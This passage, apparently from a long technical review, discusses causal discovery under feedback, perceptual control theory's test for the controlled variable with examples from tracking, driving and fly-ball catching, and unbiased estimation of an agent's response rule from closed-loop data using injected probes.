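Kennaway argues that no method that needs faithfulness can work on control systems, and supports this by reviewing several methods designed for feedback or change over time. One method excludes any variable that accumulates another, which rules out Kennaway's first controller. Its designers also recommend sampling only after short-lived responses have died away, but those responses are the only evidence of how the controller works. Another method, for graphs with cycles, requires that the behavior of each variable given its direct causes determine the behavior of the whole system. The controller doesn't meet this requirement because O and D are strongly correlated but connected only through P, which correlates with neither.

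In a 2023 paper, Weinberger replies that feedback causes no problem for causal discovery if each model stays at its own time scale. In the short-run model of the Watt governor, engine speed sets the angle of the spinning arms, the angle sets the steam supply, and the steam changes the speed. In the long-run model, the workload determines how much steam the engine needs, the steam determines the angle, and the angle determines the speed. The arrow between speed and angle is reversed, but each model is correct for its own purpose. Faithfulness fails only if someone unrolls the short-run model over enough time steps for the engine to settle. A chain of arrows then leads from a brief jolt to the workload at step 0 to the engine speed at step 100, but the two are uncorrelated.

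The bathtub example shows that an algorithm can recover the independences of the long-run model. But an evaluator who wants to know what an agent responds to needs the short-run model, and the reply offers no way to find it from correlations. Sampling before the system settles is not enough, since O and P stayed uncorrelated in Kennaway's simulations with fast disturbances. Kennaway's conclusion therefore holds for recovering a controller's mechanism from ordinary correlations, while Weinberger's holds for predicting the long-run effects of sustained changes.

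*When Dependence Disappears* describes how dependence can vanish without a controller. In its toy example, predators reduce prey growth in one phase of an ecological cycle, and the relationship reverses sign in the other. If the system spends equal time in each phase, predator numbers and prey growth look unrelated over the whole record. The paper argues that nonlinear systems produce this averaging naturally, without finely matched parameters.

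The paper seems right that this can happen, but it does not show that it happens often. The effects cancel only when the two phases have roughly equal weight. If the opposing effects are equally strong and the system spends 70 percent of its time in one phase, the average effect is 40 percent of full strength, which is usually easy to detect. An observer who records the phase can also analyze the two phases separately. The problem is more serious when the phase is hidden, and giving each variable a separate node at each time step then only partly helps.

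The paper suggests using convergent cross mapping instead. This method reconstructs a system's path from delayed copies of one variable, then checks whether another variable has similar values at times when the path is at nearby points. Critics have found that the method can fail when the variables are synchronized, which is a worry for regulated systems because a good controller's output is almost a mirror image of the disturbance.

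### Which violations show up in the data

Zhang and Spirtes, in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, examine when the data alone are enough to detect a violation of faithfulness. A violation is detectable if no causal graph would be faithful to the data, but not if some wrong graph would be.

In one of their examples, a dog bites a right-handed terrorist's right hand just as he is about to press a detonator. He presses it with his left hand instead, and the bomb goes off. The bite affects which hand he uses, and pressing the detonator affects whether the bomb explodes, but the bite makes no difference to the explosion. The bite and the explosion are independent, both overall and given which hand he uses. A chain of causes would make them dependent overall, and a common effect would make them dependent given the hand, so neither graph is faithful to the data.

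Some exact cancellations can't be detected from the data. Suppose that birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly and lower it by preventing pregnancy, and that the two effects cancel exactly. The pills and thrombosis then look like independent causes of pregnancy, and nothing in the data contradicts this wrong graph.

Zhang and Spirtes split the part of faithfulness that the PC algorithm uses into two conditions. *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang, 2012) describes both. Adjacency-faithfulness requires directly linked variables to remain dependent whatever other variables one holds constant. Orientation-faithfulness applies to three variables in a row with no direct link between the ends, and requires the dependences that the PC algorithm uses to work out the arrows' directions. If adjacency-faithfulness holds, one can detect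 any failure of orientation-faithfulness from the data. Conservative PC, a modified version of the algorithm, checks for these failures and leaves the directions undecided where it finds one. In simulations it was more accurate than ordinary PC on moderate samples, even when faithfulness held.

Zhang and Spirtes count a thermostat among the detectable cases. Switching on the furnace affects the temperature at first, but the effect disappears along a chain of later moments, as in the dog-bite story. Weinberger objects that their diagram leaves out how the device works, because it has no arrow from the temperature to the thermostat. Whether a violation is detectable also depends on what the observer records. In Kennaway's controller with a fixed reference, simultaneous readings of O, P and D fit the wrong graph O → D ← P perfectly, so that violation is undetectable.

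Other researchers have tried to assume less. Triangle-faithfulness, also from Zhang and Spirtes, rules out only certain independences among three variables that are all directly linked. *Weakening faithfulness* (Zhalama, Zhang and Mayer, 2016) uses it to make standard algorithms more robust. Spirtes and Zhang also limit how nearly the effects in a triangle may cancel in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2014). They add this limit because, under ordinary faithfulness, the true system may be arbitrarily close to a violation, so no sample size guarantees a small error.

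These conditions don't help with the controller. Kennaway checked triangle-faithfulness in the example with a moving reference, where P, E and O form a triangle, and found that six of the twelve correlations that should have been nonzero were zero.

*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2021) allows a variable to be independent of each of its causes separately, as long as it depends on two of them together. For example, a bell might usually ring when two fair coins land differently and usually stay silent when they match. The bell is independent of each coin alone but depends on the two together. In the controller, P likewise depends on O and D together, but this again reveals only the environment's half of the loop.

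### Discovery from interventions alone

*Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) uses hard interventions, instead of independence tests, to find which arrows exist in the causal graph, as well as their directions. Researchers usually build the graph from observational data and use interventions only to orient the arrows.

Three variables are enough to show why this helps. Let N1, N2 and N3 be independent random noise with mean zero, and let

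```
X1 = N1
X2 = 2·X1 + N2
X3 = 1·X1 − 0.5·X2 + N3
```

X1 affects X3 directly with strength 1 and through X2 with strength 2 × (−0.5) = −1, so the total effect is zero. Setting X1 to 3 raises the average of X2 from 0 to 6. X3 gains 3 directly and loses 3 through X2, so its average stays at 0. Its whole distribution also stays the same, because substituting the second equation into the third gives X3 = −0.5·N2 + N3, which does not contain X1. If an experimenter holds X2 at 0 and again sets X1 to 3, X2 can no longer offset the direct effect, and the average of X3 rises to 3.

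With observational data, the PC algorithm would delete the arrow from X1 to X3 and reverse the arrow between X2 and X3, returning X1 → X2 ← X3. The heating system that reads the outdoor temperature and looks up how much heat to supply has the same structure. Outdoor temperature affects the room temperature directly and through the heater, and the two effects cancel. If someone holds the heater's output constant, the room temperature starts to change with the outdoor temperature.

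The method depends on three definitions:

- A variable's *most immediate child* is a direct effect of it that it cannot reach by any other route. X2 is a most immediate child of X1. X3 is not, because X1 also affects it through X2.
- The *change set* of an intervention contains every variable whose distribution the intervention changes. For an intervention on X1 alone, it contains X1 and X2. If the experimenter is already holding X2 fixed, an intervention on X1 also changes X3.
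- *Intervention-immediacy faithfulness* requires that changing a variable always changes its most immediate children, including those that become most immediate children when the experimenter holds other variables fixed.

In a graph without cycles, every variable that has any effects has at least one most immediate child. No other path can cancel the arrow to that child, so in a linear system the assumption means that no arrow has zero strength. The example above satisfies it, since the weakest arrow has a strength of 0.5.

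The algorithm first intervenes on each variable separately and records what changes. In the example, changing X1 changes X2, and changing X2 changes X3. The algorithm then adds an arrow wherever a chain of these effects leads from one variable to another, which makes X1 → X3 a candidate. To test each candidate, it holds enough other variables fixed to block every indirect route, changes the possible cause, and deletes the arrow if the possible effect does not change. With X2 fixed, changing X1 changes X3, so the arrow X1 → X3 stays.

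If the assumptions hold and the experimenter can identify every change correctly, this procedure recovers the whole graph. The number of interventions grows with the square of the number of variables, and some interventions may have to set nearly all the variables at once. Mazaheri and colleagues also give a version for experimenters who can set only a few variables at once. It still recovers the whole graph if they can block every indirect route between any two unlinked variables while also changing the suspected cause. If they can't, the method keeps some false arrows but never deletes a real one, so it is safer than the PC algorithm for an evaluator who worries most about missing a dependence.

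Mazaheri and colleagues tested the method on 30 random graphs with 10 variables and about 25 arrows each, with 1,000 samples per intervention. They compared it with two others that use independence tests, and measured error as the number of arrows one would have to add, remove or reverse.

| Strength of arrows | Size of intervention, in standard deviations of the noise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1 | 1 | all methods perform about equally |
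| up to 1 | 5 or more | the new method is ahead of both others once it can set two variables at once |
| up to 1 | 10 | about 4 errors with no limit on how many variables it can set |
| up to 0.1 | 5 | about 6 errors, against 15 to 19 for the others |

The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because when it can set two or more variables at once, it also chooses extra experiments as it goes, while the other methods get only the data from single interventions. With weak arrows, though, it did better even when it used only single interventions. Mazaheri and colleagues present the weak-arrow test as a test of cancelling paths, but weak arrows make every dependence harder to detect, whether or not anything cancels. The arrow strengths were also random, whereas a regulated system's parameters are not. The experiments, which include no real data, therefore support the value of strong interventions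 more clearly than they show how the method would perform on a regulated system.

The method also has limits that matter for agents. It assumes that the graph has no cycles and that no unrecorded variable affects two of the recorded ones. It needs hard interventions, because a soft one leaves the variable's other causes working and so does not block the paths that cancel. Backup routes, which take over when an intervention disables the usual one, cause separate problems.

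### Unrolling an agent's feedback loop

Because a feedback loop is a cycle, using this method on an agent first requires unrolling the loop into separate time steps. A simulator already runs in such steps. The observation at one step affects the action at that step, and the action affects the world only at the next.

Independence tests can still miss causal links after unrolling. In Kennaway's first controller, the correlation between P at one step and O at the next is only a few thousandths, so the PC algorithm would probably delete that link as well. P correlates perfectly with the change in O, which a simulator's log can record exactly, but even that correlation could come from a hidden influence on both P and O.

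An intervention can reveal a dependence that feedback hides. The evaluator can overwrite one observation for one step, keep the agent's memory and other observations unchanged, and look at the next action. Feedback cannot cancel the effect on that action, because the agent's correction reaches the world only at a later step.

If the policy stays the same throughout the run and all the memory is recorded, the evaluator can also keep the number of interventions manageable by testing only links within a step and from one step to the next. Ten variables over 100 steps make 1,000 nodes, and testing every pair would take on the order of a million interventions.

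Ruling out hidden common causes is harder. An agent's memory affects many of its later actions, so the memory needs its own nodes. The same is true of any part of the world that affects more than one recorded variable. A simulator can save and restore all of this, including the random numbers. When an agent works with people or live websites, nobody can record its surroundings completely or run them again from the same point.

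On a physical robot, an action and an observation can affect each other within one time step if the step is longer than the loop's response time, which brings back the cycle. When the agent uses camera input, the evaluator cannot overwrite lane position directly, even in a simulator. Changing it requires drawing a new image, which may change other things the agent responds to.

Even a complete and correct causal graph would show only what the agent's actions depend on. A thermostat set to 18 degrees has the same graph as one set to 22, and the same graph as a faulty one that turns the heat up as the room gets warmer.

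## The test for the controlled variable

A causal graph can't show which temperature a thermostat keeps, but an experimenter can find out by warming or cooling the room and watching where the temperature settles. Powers built on this idea to develop a general method for studying people and animals, called the test for the controlled variable. The test belongs to perceptual control theory, the view that organisms act to keep their perceptions at reference values.

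### The procedure

Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, explains the test with a beaver building a dam, perhaps to silence the sound of running water. An experimenter could check by playing that sound through a loudspeaker. If the noise continues, the beaver is not controlling it. If the beaver piles material around the loudspeaker until the noise stops, noise remains a candidate for the controlled variable. Nobody had run the test systematically on dam building when Marken wrote, though observations suggested that beavers control water noise, along with other things.

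A full test goes as follows:

1. Propose a variable that the agent may be holding steady.
2. Choose a disturbance that should move this variable, and predict how far it would move if nothing controlled it.
3. Apply the disturbance and measure how far the variable actually moves.
4. Compare the two. If the variable moves as far as predicted, the agent is not controlling it against this disturbance.
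5. If it moves much less, find the action that opposed the disturbance.
6. Stop the agent from sensing the variable and repeat the disturbance. Control should now fail.
7. Try other disturbances and rival variables, until one candidate has resisted everything that ought to move it.

Unlike most experiments, this one looks for a missing effect. The effect could be missing for a trivial reason, such as a loudspeaker too quiet for the beaver to hear. Steps 2 and 5 guard against this by requiring the tester to know how large the effect should have been and what prevented it.

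In the experiment with four moving cursors, the subject chose one to hold still. Powers carried out step 6 by covering cursors with a strip of cardboard. The subject lost control of the chosen cursor when it was covered, but covering the others made no difference.

The controlled variable can also be more abstract than the position of one object. Powers asked subjects to hold some other aspect of the four-cursor display constant, without saying which. Most were baffled at first, but eventually saw that they could keep two cursors level with each other, or three in a straight line, while all of them drifted up and down. Powers counted 16 aspects that a subject could control, including the positions of the four single cursors. The subject could control only one at a time, because the stick moved in one dimension. A tester who checked only the single cursors would have concluded that these subjects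 controlled nothing.

### How to measure stability

To decide whether a variable moves "much less" than expected, Powers compared two variances. The observed variance is how much the variable really varied. The expected variance is how much it would have varied if the person's actions had been unrelated to the disturbance, and Powers calculated it by adding the variances that each would produce alone. The usual formula for the resulting stability factor is

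S = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance).

S is zero when there is no control, negative when the person's actions steady the variable, and positive when they make it less steady. In Powers's experiments, S was typically between −4 and −9 for a controlled cursor, so the cursor moved between a fifth and a tenth as much as expected. For the other cursors, S ranged from −1 to +1 in short runs and came close to zero in runs of ten minutes. Short runs are unreliable because the disturbance changed slowly, completing at most about twelve cycles in a minute. In so few cycles, the stick can easily move with or against a cursor's disturbance by chance.

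Marken's online tracking task at MindReadings uses a simpler measure, the ratio of expected to observed variation, where expected variation is what would have occurred if the person had done nothing. A ratio of 1 means no control, and a much larger ratio means good control.

The two measures can give quite different numbers for the same run. Suppose the disturbance alone would move a cursor with a standard deviation of 10 millimeters, the stick alone would do the same, and together they move it with a standard deviation of only 2. Powers's expected standard deviation is √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1, so S is about −6. Marken's expected standard deviation is 10, so the ratio is 5, or 25 using variances.

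Neither measure requires the tester to know the reference. MindReadings suggests keeping the cursor about an inch to the right of its target. The average error is then large, around 100 pixels, but stability is still high. Similarly, an agent might hold a variable very steady at a value its designers never intended, and a score based on distance from the intended value would make this look like poor control.

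The test is harder when the reference moves. In another of Powers's experiments, subjects moved the cursor up and down in a slow rhythm of their own choosing. When the disturbance began, the cursor kept its rhythm while the stick's movements became irregular. The cursor's variance was large because the subjects were moving it deliberately, so the tester must measure departures from the rhythm instead of from a fixed position. Powers did this by eye and called the method inadequate for serious work.

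### A car that follows another car

Suppose engineers train a driving policy only behind a lead car traveling at 20 meters per second, and it learns to stay 40 meters back. At that speed, the follower needs 2 seconds to cover the gap, so it is also keeping a headway of 2 seconds. The policy might be controlling the distance or the headway, and the engineers can't tell which from the training record.

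A tester now slows the lead car to 15 meters per second. If the follower kept its speed, the gap would shrink by 5 meters every second and the cars would collide after 8 seconds. Either kind of controller prevents the collision, so the gap and the headway both move less than they would without control, and both would pass a test that checked only for that. To tell the controllers apart, the tester has to look at where the gap and headway settle. A gap controller returns to a gap of 40 meters, which is now a headway of 2.67 seconds. A headway controller returns to a headway of 2 seconds, which is now a gap of 30 meters.

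The table adds a third policy, which keeps a gap of 10 meters plus the distance the car travels in 1.5 seconds.

| Speed of lead car | Gap controller | Headway controller | 10 meters plus 1.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 40 m (2 s) | 40 m (2 s) | 40 m (2 s) |
| 15 m/s | 40 m (2.67 s) | 30 m (2 s) | 32.5 m (2.17 s) |
| 5 m/s | 40 m (8 s) | 10 m (2 s) | 17.5 m (3.5 s) |

A tester with noisy measurements could easily mistake the third policy for a headway controller at 15 meters per second, but the difference is obvious at 5. A variable may pass the test because it is close to the one that the agent controls, and a larger disturbance is often the easiest way to check for this.

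Sometimes the tester needs a different kind of disturbance, such as a change in the lead vehicle's width. A policy that uses a camera might keep the lead vehicle's image at a constant width. Behind cars 1.8 meters wide, this also keeps the gap constant, whatever their speed. But behind a truck 2.5 meters wide, the policy would drop back to about 56 meters.

The tester can also check what the policy senses. If the tester freezes the speedometer reading at 20 meters per second while the lead car slows to 15, a policy that divides the gap by this reading will settle at a gap of 40 meters instead of 30. If the policy still settles at 30, it must be getting its speed from something else, such as the passing scenery.

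### Disturbances that are too strong or too fast

An agent can fail the test because it lacks the power to oppose the disturbance. If the lead car drives off at 60 meters per second and the follower's top speed is 45, the gap grows by 15 meters every second, whatever the policy controls. A baseball fielder's maximum running speed and acceleration, which *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (Postma, Smith and colleagues, 2017) considers, also put some balls out of reach however well the fielder responds.

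A disturbance can also change too quickly. Marken's ratio, calculated with standard deviations, would be about 100 for Kennaway's first controller when the disturbance takes 6.3 seconds to complete a cycle, and almost exactly 1 when the disturbance is a thousand times faster. A tester should therefore begin with slow disturbances just large enough to measure, and make them stronger or faster only after finding some control.

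### Stability without control

The opposite error is to see control where there is none. A ball in a bowl moves less when pushed than a ball on a flat table, but nothing controls its position. Cars have some of this passive stability too. With the accelerator held still, a tailwind speeds the car up only slightly, because air resistance falls at first and then grows as the car gains speed.

In a simulator, the tester can allow for this by running the same disturbance twice, once with the policy acting normally and once with its actions frozen at their earlier values. The frozen run shows how far the variable moves without control. If the variable is just as steady in that run, the environment is keeping it stable. Disabling the agent's sensors, as in step 6, is a further check, because stability that comes from the environment, like that of a ball in a bowl, doesn't depend on them.

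Marken retells a much older example from the psychologist William James. Iron filings move toward a magnet and Romeo moves toward Juliet, so both seem to be heading for a goal. But the filings stop at a card placed between them and the magnet, while Romeo changes his actions to get around or over a wall between him and Juliet.

### Two experiments on a screen

Even a person given clear instructions may control something other than what they were told to control. In Marken's online demonstration *Just Following Instructions* (2017), the participant uses a mouse to keep a colored disk, surrounded by six gray disks, about a quarter of an inch wide while the computer disturbs its size. People learn to do this well when the gray disks stay the same size, but when the gray disks grow and shrink, the colored disk grows and shrinks with them, and in the example results its size is nearly three times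 less steady. Marken concludes that people control the colored disk's size relative to its surroundings, which is indistinguishable from following the instruction while the surroundings are constant.

The changing background might also make the task harder by distracting people, but distraction alone would not make the two sizes rise and fall together.

Sometimes the tester can't find a disturbance that separates two candidate variables and that the participant can oppose. *Doing Research on Purpose* (Marken, 2014) uses computer simulations for such cases. In one such experiment, two people used a mouse to keep a cursor level with a target that moved up and down at random. They might have been controlling the vertical distance between the cursor and the target, or the angle of the line connecting them. Both are zero when the cursor is level with the target, so accurate tracking is consistent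 with either.

To distinguish the two candidates, Marken varied the horizontal gap between cursor and target from 0 to 20 centimeters. A vertical error of 1 centimeter makes an angle of about 11 degrees when the gap is 5 centimeters, but only about 3 degrees when it is 20. As the gap widens, someone who controls the angle should therefore respond more weakly to the same error and track less accurately, while someone who controls vertical distance should be unaffected. The participants could not change the gap, so the usual comparison of expected and observed movement would not work. Instead, Marken simulated a controller for each candidate, ran both on the same task, and compared their performance with the participants'.

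Each participant completed ten one-minute trials, an easy one and a difficult one at each of five separations. Both participants tracked less accurately as the separation grew. The squared correlation between their performance and the simulated performance averaged .99 for the angle controller and .51 for the distance controller.

The distance hypothesis could still hold if people control distance but fail to notice small errors when the cursor and target are far apart. A simulated distance controller with this blind spot matched the participants' overall accuracy, but it needed four extra parameters to set the size of the blind spot at each of four separations. An angle controller with some random noise in its output matched equally well with one extra parameter. Marken then compared the simulated cursor movements with the real ones moment by moment, and the angle controller's movements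 were significantly closer for both participants. The distance controller trailed the target by a steady amount, while the participants' errors varied.

This is good evidence against a controller with a blind spot, but it doesn't rule out every version of the distance hypothesis. People might perceive distance with a random error that grows with separation, which would also make their errors vary. The experiment did not test that possibility. The test can only distinguish among variables the experimenter thought of. Two people are also too few to show that everyone controls the same variable.

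### How fielders catch a fly ball

Researchers have compared more candidates for catching a baseball than for tracking a cursor. Brown University (2010) describes three explanations of how an outfielder gets to the right place:

- *Trajectory prediction.* The fielder unconsciously calculates where the ball will land. In the version that *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* describes, the fielder perceives the ball's initial direction, speed and angle, and an internal simulation does the rest.
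- *Linear optical trajectory.* The fielder runs so that the ball's image appears to travel in a straight line.
- *Optical acceleration cancellation.* The fielder watches the ball's angle of elevation and runs so that its tangent rises at a constant rate. This idea dates from 1968.

The tangent of the elevation angle is the ball's height above eye level divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. Suppose that a ball leaves the bat at eye level, travels horizontally at 10 meters per second, and returns to eye level after 4 seconds. It comes down 40 meters from the batter. Ignoring air resistance, three fielders who stand still in line with the ball would see these tangents:

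| Fielder's distance from batter | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m, where the ball comes down | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.47 |
| 50 m, too far back | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 30 m, too far forward | 0.74 | 1.96 | ball directly overhead |

The tangent of the ball's elevation angle rises at a constant rate for a fielder standing where the ball will land. The rise slows if the fielder is too far back and speeds up if the fielder is too far forward. The fielder can therefore reach the ball by running forward whenever the rise slows and backward whenever it speeds up, without knowing where the ball will land.

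Ordinary throws are a poor way to choose among these explanations. McLeod, Reed and Dienes simulated a fielder who uses an extended form of optical acceleration cancellation, which also controls how fast the fielder turns sideways to follow the ball. The simulated path was indistinguishable from real fielders' paths on the same throws. But rival explanations often predict similar paths (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025, *The predictive outfielder*).

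The simulated fielder also has to be realistic. Kistemaker, Faber and Beek (2009), in *Catching fly balls*, noted that earlier studies had ignored the catcher's acceleration and the delay between seeing and moving. Leaving these out of a simulation could lead a researcher to reject the right candidate or accept a wrong one.

Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) used virtual reality to disturb the ball's flight. The participants were eight men and four women, all experienced players, according to the Los Angeles Times (2010). They wore headsets and ran freely in a space 40 feet square. Brown Alumni Magazine's *How to Catch a Fly Ball* (2010) reports that some of the balls followed physically impossible paths and that the researchers recorded the positions of each player's head and glove. The players ran forward or backward as optical acceleration cancellation predicts. The researchers concluded that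 continuous visual information guides the running and that players don't need an internal model of the ball's path.

Shaffer, Marken and colleagues (2013) reached a different conclusion in *Chasin' choppers*, where people chased toy helicopters while the researchers continuously recorded the positions of both. A helicopter can change course at any time, so its flight disturbs the proposed variables in different ways. The results ruled out optical acceleration but did not decide between the other two candidates. A model that controls optical velocity, the speed at which the image moves, best matched where people ran, while a model in which the image follows a series of straight segments best matched the path of the image.

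Controlling optical velocity is easy to confuse with controlling optical acceleration, because an image that moves at a constant velocity has no acceleration. A sudden change in the target's course distinguishes them. A pursuer who only cancels acceleration will accept the image's new velocity, but one who controls velocity will try to restore the old one. An ordinary fly ball doesn't change course suddenly, which may be one reason the two experiments disagreed. The tasks also differed, and people may not chase a helicopter with the same strategy they use to catch a ball.

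Aguado and López-Moliner then added another candidate. Their simulated fielder keeps updating a prediction of where and when the ball will land, using visual input and assumptions about gravity and the ball's size. To test this, they raised or lowered gravity by 10 percent in virtual reality. They analyzed data from 11 people, who each faced 900 balls. Every ball started 40 meters away and landed 3 meters from where the person had been standing.

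Gravity clearly affected which way people ran. Under stronger gravity they tended to move away from the ball, as they would if they overestimated how long it would stay in the air, whereas optical acceleration cancellation predicts a move toward the ball. The predictive model reproduced this pattern, but the optical model did not, even when the researchers gave it extra free parameters. The predictive model also fitted running speeds slightly better. It explained about 98 percent of the variance both sideways and in depth, while the optical model explained 94 percent sideways and 96 percent in depth.

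Aguado and López-Moliner say that the two models are nearly indistinguishable when gravity is normal, so Fink, Foo and Warren's experiment could not have separated them. This is convincing for ordinary flights but less clear for the impossible ones, where a prediction based on gravity should sometimes have misled the players. The newer experiment was also unusual in that people moved only a few meters, could not see the ball during the last tenth of its flight, and never learned whether they had reached it. The model also needed different settings for different responses. The weight on normal gravity had to be about 19 percent to explain the running, but closer to half to explain when people pressed a button to mark the ball's arrival. The researchers suggest that people relied more on prior knowledge once the ball was out of sight.

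Hiding the ball earlier would be a more direct test, like Powers's strip of cardboard. A fielder who cancels optical acceleration needs to keep watching the ball, whereas one who has already predicted the landing place can look away and run there. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* describes a long-standing argument that skilled players do look away and run to the landing place, and notes that researchers had paid surprisingly little attention to the question.

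### Objections from psychologists

Many psychologists doubted that control systems were a good model of people. Powers quotes Chapanis, who in 1961 called the servomechanism, an automatic control device, an oversimplified model of a few restricted aspects of human behavior, and preferred the word "analogy" to "model". Powers replied that the analogy ran the other way, since engineers had designed these devices to take over tasks that only people and animals could do. He may be right about the history, but that doesn't show that most human behavior works like a control system.

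A more specific objection is that the test adds nothing to an ordinary experiment. Someone could put a heater near a thermostat, see the furnace cut back, and conclude that the thermostat controls temperature. Marken replies that the furnace might respond the same way if the thermostat controlled something else, such as humidity, so the tester has to check the proposed variable itself and try disturbances that affect one candidate but not the other. But an ordinary experimenter could do both, so the test seems better described as a careful experiment that measures the right thing than as the separate kind of science Marken takes it to be. Marken insists that no compromise between the two approaches is possible, yet also praises the fly-ball research, which psychologists began without adopting perceptual control theory.

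Marken suspects that many psychologists ignored the tracking experiments because the results seemed relevant only to skilled movement. Supporters have since tried the test on more abstract variables. In one of Powers's later experiments, people had to keep a particular US president's name on a screen while a disturbance kept changing it to the name of an earlier or later president. They succeeded by remembering the order of the presidents. Robertson and colleagues used words as disturbances to people's self-images, and predicted very accurately which words people would reject as wrong. These results suggest that control extends beyond movement. However, step 2 of the test is less exact for self-image, because it is much harder to calculate how far a word would shift it if the person did nothing.

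Marken also argues that control models typically explain over 96 percent of the variance in behavior, whereas the causes in ordinary psychology experiments rarely explain more than 30 percent. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because good tracking makes the stick mirror the disturbance, so almost any good controller will predict most of the stick's movements. In the experiment on distance and angle, for example, both simulations came close to the people's movements, and only a finer comparison distinguished them.

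### Using the test on artificial agents

Roachford (2023), in *Ensoul*, proposes the test as a way to understand and manage artificial systems that organize themselves through networks of feedback loops. Roachford also outlines two companion tests, one for whether a variable is controllable and another for a switch in control, but reports no experiments.

A simulated agent is in some ways easier to test than a beaver or a baseball player. The tester can restart it from the same state, apply one disturbance at a time, and freeze its actions to measure what would happen without control. The hard part is listing the candidate variables. People can often guess what another person is looking at, but a policy that reads camera images may control an image feature that nobody has named. If the agent clearly acts against a disturbance it is able to counteract, yet every proposed variable settles at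 a new value, the agent is probably controlling a variable that the tester has not yet proposed.

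## Measuring an agent's response rule while the loop is running

The test for the controlled variable shows what an agent holds steady and at what value, but not how strongly the agent reacts when that variable moves. Two driving policies might keep a car almost equally well centered on a calm day even though one steers five times as hard as the other for the same error. If the steering took longer to act, the stronger response could make the car swing from side to side. Flach, in *Control with an Eye for Perception*, attributes some oscillations in flight to pilots responding too strongly for the delays in their aircraft. To predict such failures, an evaluator needs the agent's response rule, which specifies quantitatively how its actions depend on its observations.

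In a closed loop, a line fitted to the agent's logged observations and actions can have the wrong slope and even the wrong sign.

### What a fitted line measures

Let y be the observation, measured as a distance from the reference, and let u be the action. Suppose that

u = −Ky + n  and  y = Gu + v.

The first equation is the agent's rule, with gain K. The noise n covers everything else that affects the action, such as random choices or responses to things the tester has not recorded. The second equation describes the environment, where G is how far one unit of action moves the observation and v is the disturbance. Apart from n and G, this is the same model as the proportional thermostat. Both equations hold at once, which suits a loop that settles between readings.

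Solving them together gives

y = (Gn + v) / (1 + GK)  and  u = (n − Kv) / (1 + GK).

The slope of the best-fitting line is cov(u, y) / var(y). If n and v are independent, the terms that multiply them together average to zero, the factor (1 + GK)² cancels, and

slope = (G var(n) − K var(v)) / (G² var(n) + var(v)).

The tester wants this to equal −K. With K = 10, G = 1 and var(n) = 1, it comes out as follows:

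| Variance of the disturbance v | Fitted slope | True slope |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −9.89 | −10 |
| 1 | −4.5 | −10 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −10 |
| 0.01 | +0.89 | −10 |

In the last row, the agent pushes the observation back toward the reference, with an action ten times as large as the change in the observation, but the estimate makes it appear to push the observation away. A longer log would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

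The formula is an average of −K and 1/G, weighted by the shares of the variance in y that come from v and n, respectively. When the disturbance v moves the observation, the action follows according to the agent's rule, with slope −K. When the agent's own noise n moves the action, the observation follows according to the environment's rule, and fitting that relationship backward gives 1/G. An agent with no noise would give exactly −K, but few trained agents are noise-free, since many choose partly at random and most respond to more than one thing.

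*Comparison of Methods for Identifying Pilot Describing Functions from Closed-Loop Operating Records* (Wingrove, 1971) showed the same bias in a simulated pilot whose response rule was known. The fitted rules were close to the true one when there was a moderate outside disturbance, but without any they moved toward the inverse of the aircraft's response, which corresponds to 1/G here.

### Adding a disturbance the tester knows

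The tester can remove the bias by injecting a disturbance and recording it. If v is that disturbance, then

cov(u, v) = −K var(v) / (1 + GK)  and  cov(y, v) = var(v) / (1 + GK),

and the first divided by the second is exactly −K. In other words, the tester measures how far the probe moves the action and how far it moves the observation, then divides. G and the agent's noise cancel out, so the ratio is −10 in every row of the table. The tester doesn't have to record the natural disturbances either. If the environment adds unrecorded disturbances to the probe, the same ratio works as long as the probe is independent of them.

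Statisticians call a signal used this way an instrumental variable. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) uses one to remove feedback bias when identifying linear systems. *On Frequency Response Function Identification for Advanced Motion Control* (2020) compares the two approaches for precision machines. It finds significant bias in the direct fit but none in the estimate based on how both signals respond to the probe.

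Real responses also take time, so engineers often calculate the ratio separately at each frequency to measure the delay of the response as well as its strength. Earlier researchers had done this for a pilot who held the pitch of a simulated jet transport steady against a disturbance that combined eight sine waves. Wingrove fitted the pilot's rule directly to the same data and got broadly similar results. The formula predicts this agreement when the disturbance is large compared with the agent's noise. Here, the noise made up about 14.5 percent of the pilot's output.

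The ratio equals −K only if the probe is independent of the agent's noise and reaches the action only through y. A tester can ensure the first condition by generating the probe at random. Van den Hof, Dankers and Weerts (2017), in *Identification in Dynamic Networks*, state a general version of the second condition for networks with many connected parts.

The second condition is easy to break. Suppose the probe is a side wind and the car's camera also shows trees bending, so the policy steers against half of the wind before the car has moved. Its rule is now u = −10y − 0.5v + n. With G = 1, the measured ratio is −21, although the response to y is still −10. If the policy canceled all of the wind in advance, the probe would not move y at all, and the tester would be dividing by zero. The heating system that reads the outdoor temperature is an example. The tester can check for this problem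 by repeating the measurement with a different disturbance, such as a sloping road. If the two ratios disagree, at least one probe probably reaches the action by another route.

The tester can also add the probe to the agent's action before it reaches the environment. The ratio is still −K if u is the action the agent chose. If u is the total, including the probe, the ratio is 1/G, which depends only on the environment.

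The two halves of the loop are easy to confuse, as an industrial example shows. Anantharaman, Gonzalez Rojas and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data*, consider a controller that keeps a stream of liquid at a set temperature by adjusting the temperature of a hotter stream. Their equations imply that varying only the temperature of the incoming cold stream, a disturbance, can identify the controller, because dividing the hot stream's response by the controlled temperature's response leaves only the controller's rule, with its sign reversed. The experiment can't separate the effect of the disturbance from the effect of the controller's actions. They write, however, that it can't identify the controller.

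### How large and how varied the probe must be

A small probe gives the right answer on average but needs a lot of data. After N independent readings, the standard error of the estimated gain is roughly

(1 + GK) × sd(n) / (sd(probe) × √N),

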